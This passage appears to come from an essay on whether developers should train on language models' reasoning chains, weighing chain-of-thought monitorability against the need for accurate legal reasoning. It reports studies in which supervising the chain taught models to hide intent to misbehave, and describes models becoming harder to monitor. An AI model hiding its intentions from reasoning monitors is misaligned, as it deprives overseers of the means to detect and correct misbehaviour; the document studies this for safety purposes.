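Some safety researchers would prefer that developers not train reasoning this way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which reason in human language give overseers a rare opportunity, because a monitor can read the reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

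In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often plainly stated their intent to misbehave, but that strong supervision applied directly to the chain could teach models to hide that intent while continuing to misbehave. The reasoning is useful as a record partly because training has not rewarded the model for how it looks. Preference training on reasoning chains deliberately favours certain chains, so a reassuring chain might mean that the model reasons well, or only that it has learned what graders like.

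The other side argues that specialists need clear and accurate reasoning. A lawyer can't responsibly tell a client that a claim is in time without knowing when the limitation period started and under which law. If the untrained chain is muddled or cites rules that don't exist, it is useless for this purpose, however candid it is. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Winter (2026) insists that advances in AI capabilities must not make AI less scrutable. Both sides could endorse that, but they disagree about whether training makes reasoning easier to scrutinise or only nicer to read.

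Defenders of training can add that leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't protect it from pressure. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several reasons to expect reasoning to become less informative anyway, including penalties on length, accidental or indirect pressure from other stages of training, and larger models relying less on written steps. Ordinary DPO on whole responses applies such pressure, since most of the update applies to the reasoning chain even when the label concerns only the answer.

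Evidence of this decline is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better also reason better without a written chain. It also finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chains contain. These abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. The finding about model-generated data matters here because models write the chains in most of the preference pairs that developers use.

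*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's tests. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. This could mean that training on reasoning has less monitorability left to damage, or that what remains deserves more protection.

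In their 2026 statements, the laboratories lean towards protecting their ability to monitor reasoning. Guan and colleagues call this monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it monitors its models during internal use, and that models may be much easier to catch if they state misaligned intentions in their reasoning. Tests of how well Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning gave weak evidence that it is harder to monitor than earlier Claude models.

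Anthropic also treats it as a mistake when reasoning reaches the part of training that calculates rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that this happened in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It adds that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models didn't rely much on monitoring their reasoning. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training and other processes and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Its August report said the mistake affected 2.7% or more of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the trading platform Webull. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

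These statements concern general-purpose models, many of which act with some autonomy. A legal model that only answers questions has fewer chances to do what a monitor is meant to detect, so its developer gives up less by training on its reasoning. The case for restraint is stronger if the same model also runs software or handles money.

What the labels reward also matters. If a developer rejects chains because they reveal a bad motive, the model can satisfy the developer without losing the motive. A lawyer who rejects the grace-year chain is objecting to a false statement of law, so the model can satisfy the lawyer by reasoning correctly. But it might instead leave out the invented rule and give the same answer without a reason, which is why the cases with changed dates matter more than how the chain reads.

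One compromise is to leave the chain ungraded and train the model to write a separate justification for the expert. A lawyer can check the dates and sources in an argument about a limitation period, and judge whether the argument is sound, without knowing how the model reached its answer. But if the model reached its answer some other way, a sound justification in one case doesn't show that it will get the next case right. Training on the justification can also change the chain, because the same network writes both.
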